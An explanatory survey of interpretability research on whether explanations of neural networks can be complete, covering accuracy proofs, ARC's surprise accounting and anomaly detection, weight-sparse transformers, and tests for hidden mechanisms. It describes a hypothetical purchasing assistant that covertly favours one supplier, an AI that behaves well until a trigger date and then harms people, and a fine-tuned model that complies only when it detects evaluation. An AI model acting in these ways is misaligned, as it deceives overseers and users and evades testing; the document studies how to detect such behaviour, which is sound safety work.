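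Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for the sub-cubic proof, so it covers two numbers at a time and uses a worst-case bound for the third. It relies on more of the explanation of how the network works, including the finding that the attention a number receives barely depends on the last number in the sequence.

Assuming the worst case for each part of a network separately can give a bound that is much too loose. Suppose two parts add to the same score, and both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the first part adds 5 and the second subtracts 5. When y is 0, the signs are reversed. The second part also varies by up to 0.1 with another number, z. The true total never falls below −0.1, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately adds −5 and −5.1 to get a bound of −10.1, which no input produces. The averaging trick, which Gross and colleagues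 call "mean+diff", takes the second part's average for each value of y and adds it to the first part before taking the minimum. The large terms then cancel, and the bound becomes −0.1. In the sub-cubic proof, this trick doubles the accuracy they can prove.

The network computes its attention scores from a product of several matrices. This product is very simple, since one component, the size of the number being attended to, is about 620 times stronger than the next. Each matrix in the product is also close to a simple form, with a small leftover. In the real network, these leftovers mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody has explained why. A proof that avoids multiplying out the matrices must therefore assume that the leftovers reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude above the true error, which makes the bound on accuracy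 useless.

Even an unimportant part of a network can ruin a proof if its effect is estimated too loosely. The direct path hardly affects the answers, but when Gross and colleagues used a generic estimate to bound its unexplained part, the proven accuracy fell from 63.3% to 0.0003%. A low proven accuracy may therefore mean that the unexplained part is harmful, or only that nobody can show it is harmless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers.

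The bounds still depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple form gave tighter bounds. Other researchers have since used proofs to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published accounts of the same kind of network that each looked valid but contradict each other. The networks perform group operations, such as finding the single shuffle equivalent to two shuffles in a row. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests a new account of these networks against the earlier ones by turning each into a proof. The new account gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds, which is a better reason to prefer it than how plausible it sounds.

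People have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to applying them to larger networks. It proposes deriving the proof from a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one dictionary. But crosscoders have reconstruction error too, and in the network the paper studies, reconstruction got worse with depth. A proof would have to allow for the worst case of that error.

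### Treating the remainder as random

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on the largest-number task, but its researchers don't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

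ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which makes a guess about a network by taking into account whatever structure someone has pointed out and presuming that the rest has none. Gabriel Wu, an ARC researcher, wrote one for the largest-number network, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

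A proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained remainder could do, whereas a heuristic explanation treats the remainder as noise. Treating it as noise is usually more realistic, but it fails in the case that worries the purchasing assistant's operator. If she treated everything outside the goal variable as noise, she would expect the assistant's errors to favour no particular supplier, and her estimate would be wrong until someone pointed out the assistant's habit of favouring one. ARC accepts that such estimates are open to revision and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

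To decide when a search has gone far enough, ARC uses surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling a coin toss is worth 1 bit. The total for an explanation is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts everything that had to "work out" for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 input combinations.

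| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 results is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, which leaves 256 bits unexplained. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so stating that the circuit's last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and reduces the unexplained part to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The patterns show that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so the final OR always gives TRUE and nothing is left to explain.

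This approach deals with explanations that are accurate but uninformative, such as the trivial model in causal abstraction. Checking all 256 cases one by one would also account for the output perfectly, but it would use 256 bits. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation only if no other explanation uses fewer bits.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits. An explanation with a total surprise higher than this has probably missed some structure.

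### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values:

h ← ReLU(W h + w x)

Here x is the new number, W and w are weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

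The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. After it reads both numbers, one hidden value is max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other is max(0, x₀ − x₁), and the output scores always identify the smaller number. The trained network works in nearly the same way and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs.

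To explain that figure, ARC looks at the difference between the network's two scores:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions contains the point (x₀, x₁). The network is right whenever Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the signs match. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, so the coefficients there must be almost equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), which tilts the network's dividing line about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct one in each of these two regions. The network is wrong in the two slivers between the lines, which make up about one part in 12,900 of a full turn, very close to the error rate ARC measured.

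ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- It checked the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four entries of W was larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
- It checked which coefficient was larger in four regions, for 4 bits.
- It checked that the coefficients agreed to one part in 2¹¹ in two regions, for 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation predicts the error rate nearly exactly. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, and therefore claims to understand this network fully. ARC did not count the optimization separately.

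The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking each one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. It also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

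With 432 parameters, 16 hidden values and sequences of ten numbers, ARC's understanding is only partial. This network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that two of the hidden values, or neurons, are almost isolated from the others. One holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and the other holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more neurons build on these two. After the numbers 3, 7 and 5, for instance, the five neurons hold roughly the following:

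| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the maximum without the latest number | 7 |
| 4 | how much the latest number raises the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | the maximum of all the numbers, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | the maximum without the second-latest number, minus the latest | 0 |
| 1 | the maximum without the third-latest number, minus the latest | 2 |

Taking the maximum of a list with one number left out is useful because, if that number is the largest, the result is the second largest. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

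But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 have no known counterpart in it. The 11 neurons without a clear explanation mostly have denser connections than the other five, and the descriptions of those five are approximations whose errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC says its explanation is incomplete. The hand-built network's higher accuracy doesn't make it more complete, because an explanation of the trained network would also have to account for the 4.7% of inputs on which the trained network fails.

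### Competing with random sampling

Surprise accounting is a very demanding test, so ARC has concentrated on an easier one. ARC asks whether an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its weights can be as close as one from running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate that is typically within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider passing this test a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo networks and has posed the 432-parameter case as an open challenge.

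ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the general conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, that every network architecture has an estimator that takes a network's weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε, and estimates the network's average output. In about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator should achieve a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network has n input bits and outputs 1 on the hundred inputs checked, while the known structure suggests an average output of 0. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic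 estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the known structure gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input.

An explanation could meet the requirements stated so far by simply containing the answer. ARC's final version therefore requires the estimator to use one explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Another version requires an algorithm that produces the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training.

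Cryptography gives a reason to watch a network's training. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out that most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can feasibly learn more from the finished code than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its algorithm this way, studying the finished weights would not reveal it. Ordinary training may come nowhere near this worst case.

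The practical appeal of a full explanation is greatest for rare behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in total. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the same unusual inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

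*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) is ARC's best result so far. It presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights when the inputs come from a normal distribution. The method uses the known distribution of the inputs to calculate, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and some higher-order statistics, without running any inputs through the network. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width.

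In experiments on networks of width 256, the fastest versions of the method were about 1,000 times better than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. For rare events, the method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,700 with a relative error below 30%, using the computation needed for about 5,700 samples. At such low probabilities, sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero.

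The guarantees apply only to networks before training, whose random weights contain no learned mechanism, so these results don't show that the method would find the XOR network's second route or the assistant's habit. The open problems listed by Wu and colleagues include trained networks, very deep networks, narrow networks, and inputs for which researchers have examples but no formula. The same researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

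A complete explanation also doesn't have to be readable by people to serve ARC's goal. ARC expects that an adequate explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network fails. The operator might learn that her assistant makes a bad purchase once in 50,000 orders, but not why.

### Networks trained to have few connections

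Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

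They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they trained on-off switches to find the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15. The circuit's nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model of similar ability.

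The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in an early MLP detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the information in the second to predict the matching mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A researcher could therefore check the other 32 one by one, which would be impractical for a neuron with thousands of connections.

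Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. Ablating everything outside the circuit preserved performance on its task, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. They replaced each ablated value with its average over all the training text. This is stricter than averaging over the task's text, which would miss parts that stay constant throughout the task, like B in the A × B example. Copying values between paired prompts would also miss some parts. In one task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so copying would miss whatever carries the name to the end of the text.

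The researchers also used one circuit to make a prediction, which they tested on the whole network. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the model should start closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the rest of the network was running and did not compensate.

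The same circuit also shows how a published account can leave out a duplicate. Attention in layer 2 writes the bracket average to the residual stream, and attention in layer 3 does essentially the same thing, which strengthens the signal. For simplicity, Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's, after checking that the two were nearly interchangeable. Replacing layer 3's signal with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss on general text by 0.0007, while removing layer 3's signal altogether raised it by 0.004. The simplification is reasonable for describing the algorithm, but someone who wants to switch the algorithm off would also have to account for layer 3.

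The researchers don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. In early tests, it was much harder for a circuit to pass when the omitted nodes were treated as in causal scrubbing than when they were mean-ablated. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, which a label such as "detects quotation marks" leaves out.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense models it tested, including Pythia-70M. Weights of zero need no explanation, so most parameters in the sparse models are already accounted for. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining weights individually does not yet explain what they do together.

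Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

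They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using small functions, called bridges, that translate between their activations. A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense one. When they changed the node for quotation mark type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar change for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

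The bridges have the problems of replacement described earlier. Each one works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it leaves some of the dense activation untranslated. During training, the researchers also tested only combinations that switch from one model to the other once, because testing every mixture of sparse and dense layers would take too long. Two successful edits show that some of the dense model's computation runs through the matched nodes, but not how much runs elsewhere.

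### From small networks to large ones

ARC notes that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. So far its researchers have not fully understood any with more than 32 parameters. Size is not the only obstacle, since researchers have proved useful bounds on the accuracy of the largest-number transformer, which has several thousand parameters. They could do this because one simple mechanism accounts for almost all of what that network does, and even then the tightest bounds came from the proofs that relied least on understanding it.

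Every success also depends on stating precisely what the explanation should cover. The largest-number proofs cover accuracy on four numbers chosen uniformly at random, and ARC's estimates cover normally distributed inputs. There is no such formula for a large model's inputs, and "never favours a supplier for the wrong reason" is much harder to define precisely than "outputs the largest number". A complete account of the assistant's accuracy on uniformly random orders might explain little about its accuracy on the orders it receives.

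Gao and colleagues made their networks easier to explain by changing how they trained them, so their results don't show that an ordinary network has circuits this small. They expect that their method will never fully explain a frontier model, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

They suggest two less ambitious uses. Researchers could build a series of sparse models, up to roughly GPT-3's ability, and search them for patterns that recur in larger models. They could also train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of text, such as examples of deception or goal-seeking. This narrow model would suit the purchasing assistant's operator better, but it could miss any mechanism her examples don't trigger, as could a sparse autoencoder trained on narrow text.

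## Can an alignment target defined on internals require completeness?

The main attraction of stating a target abstractly is that different networks can meet it. The operator of the purchasing assistant wants a target that will outlast the current model, so she writes that the assistant's choice of supplier should depend only on her instruction and the offers. Because this target doesn't mention attention heads or weights, both this year's network and a larger one trained from a different random start could meet it.

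She also wants the target to rule out the assistant's habit of favouring one supplier. She could require a complete account of the network, but that account would describe the network's particular heads, their backups and the interference between its idle circuits, all of which will be different in the next network. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't even get the same components from two decompositions of a single network. So the stricter she makes the requirement, the less it applies to other networks.

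### Every detail or every relevant detail

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about explaining brains and cells. On the mechanistic view, scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. Critics object that on this view every added detail is an improvement, so a complete explanation of spatial memory would have to go down to fundamental physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, denies holding that more detail is always better. He accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that even a simulation of a whole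 brain should include only causally relevant detail.

That leaves the question of what counts as relevant. Craver and David Kaplan proposed judging completeness against a contrast: why did this happen rather than that? Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, set out a procedure for this that Kohár and Krickel developed. Their example is a neuron whose electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. The researcher would have to:

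1. identify the mechanism behind the actual peak;
2. identify the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks;
3. find the one among these that is most similar to the actual mechanism;
4. list the differences between those two, keeping only the ones that all the higher-peaking mechanisms share.

The final list is the explanation, and it is complete for that question.

The same procedure gives sensible answers for the logic gates in the ablation experiments. For a gate that computes A OR B with both inputs on, the question is why the output is 1 rather than 0. The output is 0 only if both inputs are off, so both differences go on the list, and an account that names only A is incomplete. A gate that computes A AND B outputs 0 in three cases, which share only the fact that at least one input is off. The explanation for an output of 1 is therefore "both inputs are on", which again involves A and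 B.

*The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (Baetu, 2015) proposes a different check, simulating the described parts to see whether they are enough to produce the phenomenon. This resembles the faithfulness test for circuits and, like that test, would miss the second input of an OR gate.

An abstract explanation can be complete in the contrastive sense. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study of why some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits and others don't. The proposed answer is that the deficits come with greater damage to the brain's hubs, the regions that normally have the most connections. Listing every connection in every patient's brain would add nothing to this answer, because the brains differ in those details but share the damage to their hubs. Krickel and colleagues don't claim that the answer is complete, since the exact degree of damage may matter too,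 but a detail counts as missing only if it would help explain the deficits.

Leaving out detail can also make a claim stronger. "When asked for the cheapest offer, the assistant buys the cheapest" covers more cases than the same sentence restricted to orders in English. The operator's abstract target is therefore stricter than a detailed one with many conditions would be.

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) requires an explanation of how a system works to reveal some of its mechanism, though not all of it. A model that describes only a mechanism's inputs and outputs explains the system's behaviour no better than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". The trivial model in causal abstraction, which represents the entire network as one arrow, fails this requirement.

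An alignment target has to specify the contrast. The habit is relevant if the operator asks why the assistant bought from one supplier rather than another, but probably not if she asks why it placed an order rather than asking for clarification. She can choose the question in advance, but she can't carry out the second step of the procedure, because nobody has a list of all the mechanisms that could make a trained network choose the wrong supplier. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure a regulative ideal, something to aim at rather than a recipe. In practice, the operator has to test the unexplained remainder without knowing what is in it.

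### Five forms of the requirement

The requirement that nothing relevant is missing can take at least five forms. The table compares what each would require and how close researchers are to testing it.

| Requirement | What it demands | Measure that would test it | How near the measure is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total account | A description of everything in the network, whether or not it affects the behaviour | Surprise accounting | ARC has applied it to networks with up to 32 parameters |
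| Average cap | Removing the remainder changes predictions by less than a set amount, on average over stated inputs | KL divergence, or pretraining compute recovered | Usable now, but scores are low: about 12% of compute recovered in a small language model |
| No-bypass condition | With the mapped variables held fixed, nothing else can change whether the output falls in a named class | Interchange interventions, used as a mediation test | Usable now where someone has found the variables, but only on sampled inputs |
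| Worst-case cap | No permitted change to the remainder moves the output by more than a set amount | A search for harmful masks, or a proof | Searches run on small language models but can't rule out worse cases; proofs exist only for very small networks |
| Run-time flag | The system raises an alarm when something outside the explanation drives an output | Rates of false and missed alarms from a mechanistic anomaly detector | No agreed definition of "the same mechanism" yet |

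Requiring a complete account restricts what researchers may leave out of their description, but it doesn't restrict the network. The operator could have a perfect description of the assistant's habit of favouring one supplier while the habit continued. She would then know what to remove, which is valuable, but a target that required only a complete account would already be met.

The average cap restricts the network, but it treats all changes to the predictions alike. A remainder that changes the wording of every confirmation email but never the choice of supplier may exceed the cap, while one that changes only the supplier on 3 orders in 100 may stay well below it. The worst-case cap would catch those three orders if the search were good enough, but it can also reject a network because of interference between idle circuits that no ordinary input would line up in the same direction.

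The no-bypass condition comes closest to the philosophers' idea of completeness relative to a contrast, because it applies only to the outputs the operator names.

### The no-bypass condition in numbers

Suppose an operator has asked the assistant to choose the cheaper of two offers, one from supplier A and one from supplier B, for each of 100 orders. Researchers have found a variable D in the network that holds A's price minus B's, so B is cheaper when D is positive. When B is an unfamiliar supplier, D runs from −$49.50 to +$49.50 in steps of one dollar.

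The assistant buys from B whenever

D + 3F > 0

where F is 1 if B is the favoured supplier and 0 otherwise. The habit is worth three dollars to B, and it reaches the choice without passing through D. The favoured supplier also happens to quote $10 less than an unfamiliar one would on every order.

The operator can observe two of the four rows below by running the assistant normally. The other two require an intervention, because they combine one supplier's name with the price gap from the other supplier's offers.

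| B's name | Price gap written into D | Orders that go to B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | From the unfamiliar supplier's prices | 50 |
| Favoured | From the unfamiliar supplier's prices | 53 |
| Unfamiliar | From the favoured supplier's prices | 60 |
| Favoured | From the favoured supplier's prices | 63 |

The table splits the favoured supplier's 13 extra orders into two effects. The natural indirect effect, which runs through D, is 60 − 50 = 10 orders, and the natural direct effect, which bypasses D, is 53 − 50 = 3 orders. From the first and last rows alone, the operator would learn only the total, and the supplier's lower prices would seem to explain it. Both quantities come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect between the routes it takes. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions compute them in a neural network.

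An average direct effect of zero wouldn't be enough to satisfy the condition. If the assistant gave the favoured supplier a three-dollar advantage on English orders and a three-dollar penalty on all others, the two could cancel exactly. The condition therefore has to hold for every pair of orders b and s:

Choice(s; D ← D(b)) = Choice(b)

The researcher runs the network on order b and records the value of D. She then runs it on order s, overwrites D with the recorded value, and checks whether the choice is the same as on b. If D carries everything that matters for the choice, no other difference between the two orders should change that choice.

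She can run this test without suspecting that names matter. If half of all orders involve the favoured supplier, a randomly chosen pair differs in F half the time. On 3% of orders, the price gap falls within the range where the habit is decisive, so about 1.5% of random swaps fail. With 200 swaps, she has about a 95% chance of at least one failure.

The no-bypass condition is stricter than requiring a perfect interchange score. In the XOR network, a researcher could make every interchange test pass by adding an arrow to her model from t directly to the output, but the no-bypass condition forbids that arrow. Very different networks could still satisfy the condition, since the rest of the computation can affect the wording of an order, and D can sit in one unit or be spread over a thousand.

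However, the condition is easy to satisfy if the researcher chooses the wrong variable. Suppose she maps the assistant's final preference between the two suppliers instead of the price gap. That variable already includes the habit, so nothing bypasses it and every swap passes even though the habit remains. The operator must therefore also require that the variable contain only what it should. Here, D must stay the same when B's name changes and the prices don't.

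The test also covers only the orders the researcher tries, so it can easily miss a route outside D that runs on very few orders.

### An alarm for unfamiliar mechanisms

The run-time flag is meant for these cases, in which something that never ran during testing runs later. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Xu starts with a factory, where inspectors may not know every way a product can be faulty but can measure many normal products and set aside any that differ too much. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to how an AI system reaches its output. Researchers take a set of cases where the system behaved well and find an explanation of that behaviour. When the system later produces an output that the explanation doesn't account for, they take the system offline and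 retrain it.

Xu and Filan discuss an AI system that checks the date before every action and behaves well until day 50, when it turns on people. Its training ends on day 40, so it passes every test. But any adequate explanation of its good behaviour has to include that the date check always came out the same way, since otherwise it would not explain why the system never did any harm. On day 50, the check comes out differently and that part of the explanation fails, so a detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the system is about to do.

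But many harmless things are also new. A system trained only on text from before 2024 might raise an alarm the first time it sees the year 2024. Xu therefore separates two situations. In one, new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. After a million trusted cases, a signal that has never varied should vary on a new case with a probability of about one in a million, so flagging every such change causes few false alarms. At 10,000 orders a day, the purchasing assistant would raise one roughly every 100 days.

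That estimate is for one signal, but a large network could have many that never varied on the trusted cases. With 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one changes on a new order could be as high as about 1%, or 100 false alarms a day. The actual rate depends on how often the signals change together.

The other situation is harder, because the new cases come from a different source. Filan describes an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia, which is unlike anything in its training. Xu hopes the detector would not flag the system as long as it gathers and reports facts in its usual way, just as it should not flag a system that adds larger numbers than before with the same algorithm. Filan then asks about a system advising the Russian military command, which would have to think about problems it had never faced. At a high enough level of description, its reasoning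 might count as the same, but so might the reasoning of a system that waits for a chance to take over and then takes it. Xu accepts this objection. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the detector, as philosophers do when they choose a contrast.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three problems: defining "explanation" formally, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a particular output happened for the reason a given explanation describes. It treats finding explanations as the main technical risk. Researchers might be able to search for an explanation and the network during the same training if the explanation needed no more parameters than the network, but it sometimes needs more. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, fit into about 200 bits, while explaining a regularity in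 it may involve a pattern of 250 cells. The pattern matters only if it turns up often enough by chance, though, so finding it might take no more computation than running the simulation.

The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people, so this goal is less ambitious than that of most interpretability research. ARC contrasts it with retargeting a system's internal search, which would require a qualitatively different kind of understanding.

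The run-time flag has a serious gap in the case of the purchasing assistant, because it would catch the habit only if the habit had affected none of the trusted orders. Otherwise the explanation of those orders includes the habit, and the detector treats it as normal. A complete explanation and a run-time flag therefore conflict to some extent, because an explanation that covers every mechanism in the network leaves the detector nothing to flag as unfamiliar.

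### Whether behavioural tests already cover the remainder

For many systems, none of this is necessary. If the unexplained remainder matters, it will change what the assistant does, and the operator can test that. In the example, an auditor who has the price lists can find the three orders without looking inside the network.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal reason why such tests can fail. He treats alignment as a hidden property θ that determines how a system behaves in every situation, and asks whether the results of a test protocol E can identify it. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability:

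P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the test can produce

In that case, no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart. This is an old problem, since finite tests always leave some behaviour unobserved. Santos-Grueiro adds that a system may receive a signal correlated with being under test, such as the style of the prompts, and behave differently depending on it. Under stated assumptions about what the system can do and what the tester can observe, passing the tests then shows only that the system belongs to a class of systems that comply when tested.

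One assistant might always buy the cheapest offer, while another does so only on orders that look like tests. More tests would not tell them apart, because both would buy the cheapest offer in every test.

Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when told explicitly in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. He presents this as proof that such a system can exist, not as evidence that models develop the behaviour by themselves. But the assumption that models can recognise tests is realistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

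Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs. That is true, but internal tests aren't automatically enough either. If a researcher runs interchange tests on the second assistant using only test orders, the part that handles real orders stays inactive, like H2 when t is 0, so the two assistants would pass the same swaps. To tell them apart, she would have to push the inactive parts into states that test orders don't produce, as a worst-case search does, or monitor the assistant while it handles real orders. So the argument against relying on behaviour supports the worst-case cap and the run-time flag more than it supports internal tests in general.

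### Whether deployment should wait

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that evidence about a system's internals is useful, but argue that it shouldn't decide whether anyone may use the system. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want to authorise AI systems in a similar way, for one specific use at a time.

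They propose six requirements: the authorised use covers what people actually use the system for, someone can check its outputs, someone monitors it after release, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and there is a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so a system that fails any one of them scores 0 however good the evidence about its internals is.

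This is a strong objection to requiring a complete account of a model before deployment, a condition that would rule out every large model in use. It is weaker against the narrower requirements. Konrad and colleagues say that understanding a system's mechanism is unnecessary when people can check its outputs independently. This holds for an assistant that buys printer paper, but less so for one that negotiates long contracts, because nobody may know for years which supplier would have been best. Monitoring can lead to a system's withdrawal only if somebody notices that it has failed. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models able to recognise tests can undermine the checks, and answer that many independent evaluators are better than one. That helps when evaluators make different mistakes, but not if they all miss the same hidden behaviour.

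The proposed alternative isn't in place either. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

Their main evidence against relying on internals comes from a clinical setting, where a model's internal representations detected hazards far more reliably than its output responded to them, a gap of 53 percentage points. They take this to show that understanding doesn't always lead to better behaviour, which is fair. But it also supports the no-bypass condition, because the information about the hazard was in the network and the output often didn't depend on it. The model would have met a target that required only the right internal variable, but not one that also required the output to depend on that variable.

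### Whether partial understanding is enough

Some interpretability researchers have given up on completeness as a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

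In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise evaluations. Simple steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, had worked better there than more complex methods. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda argued that picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

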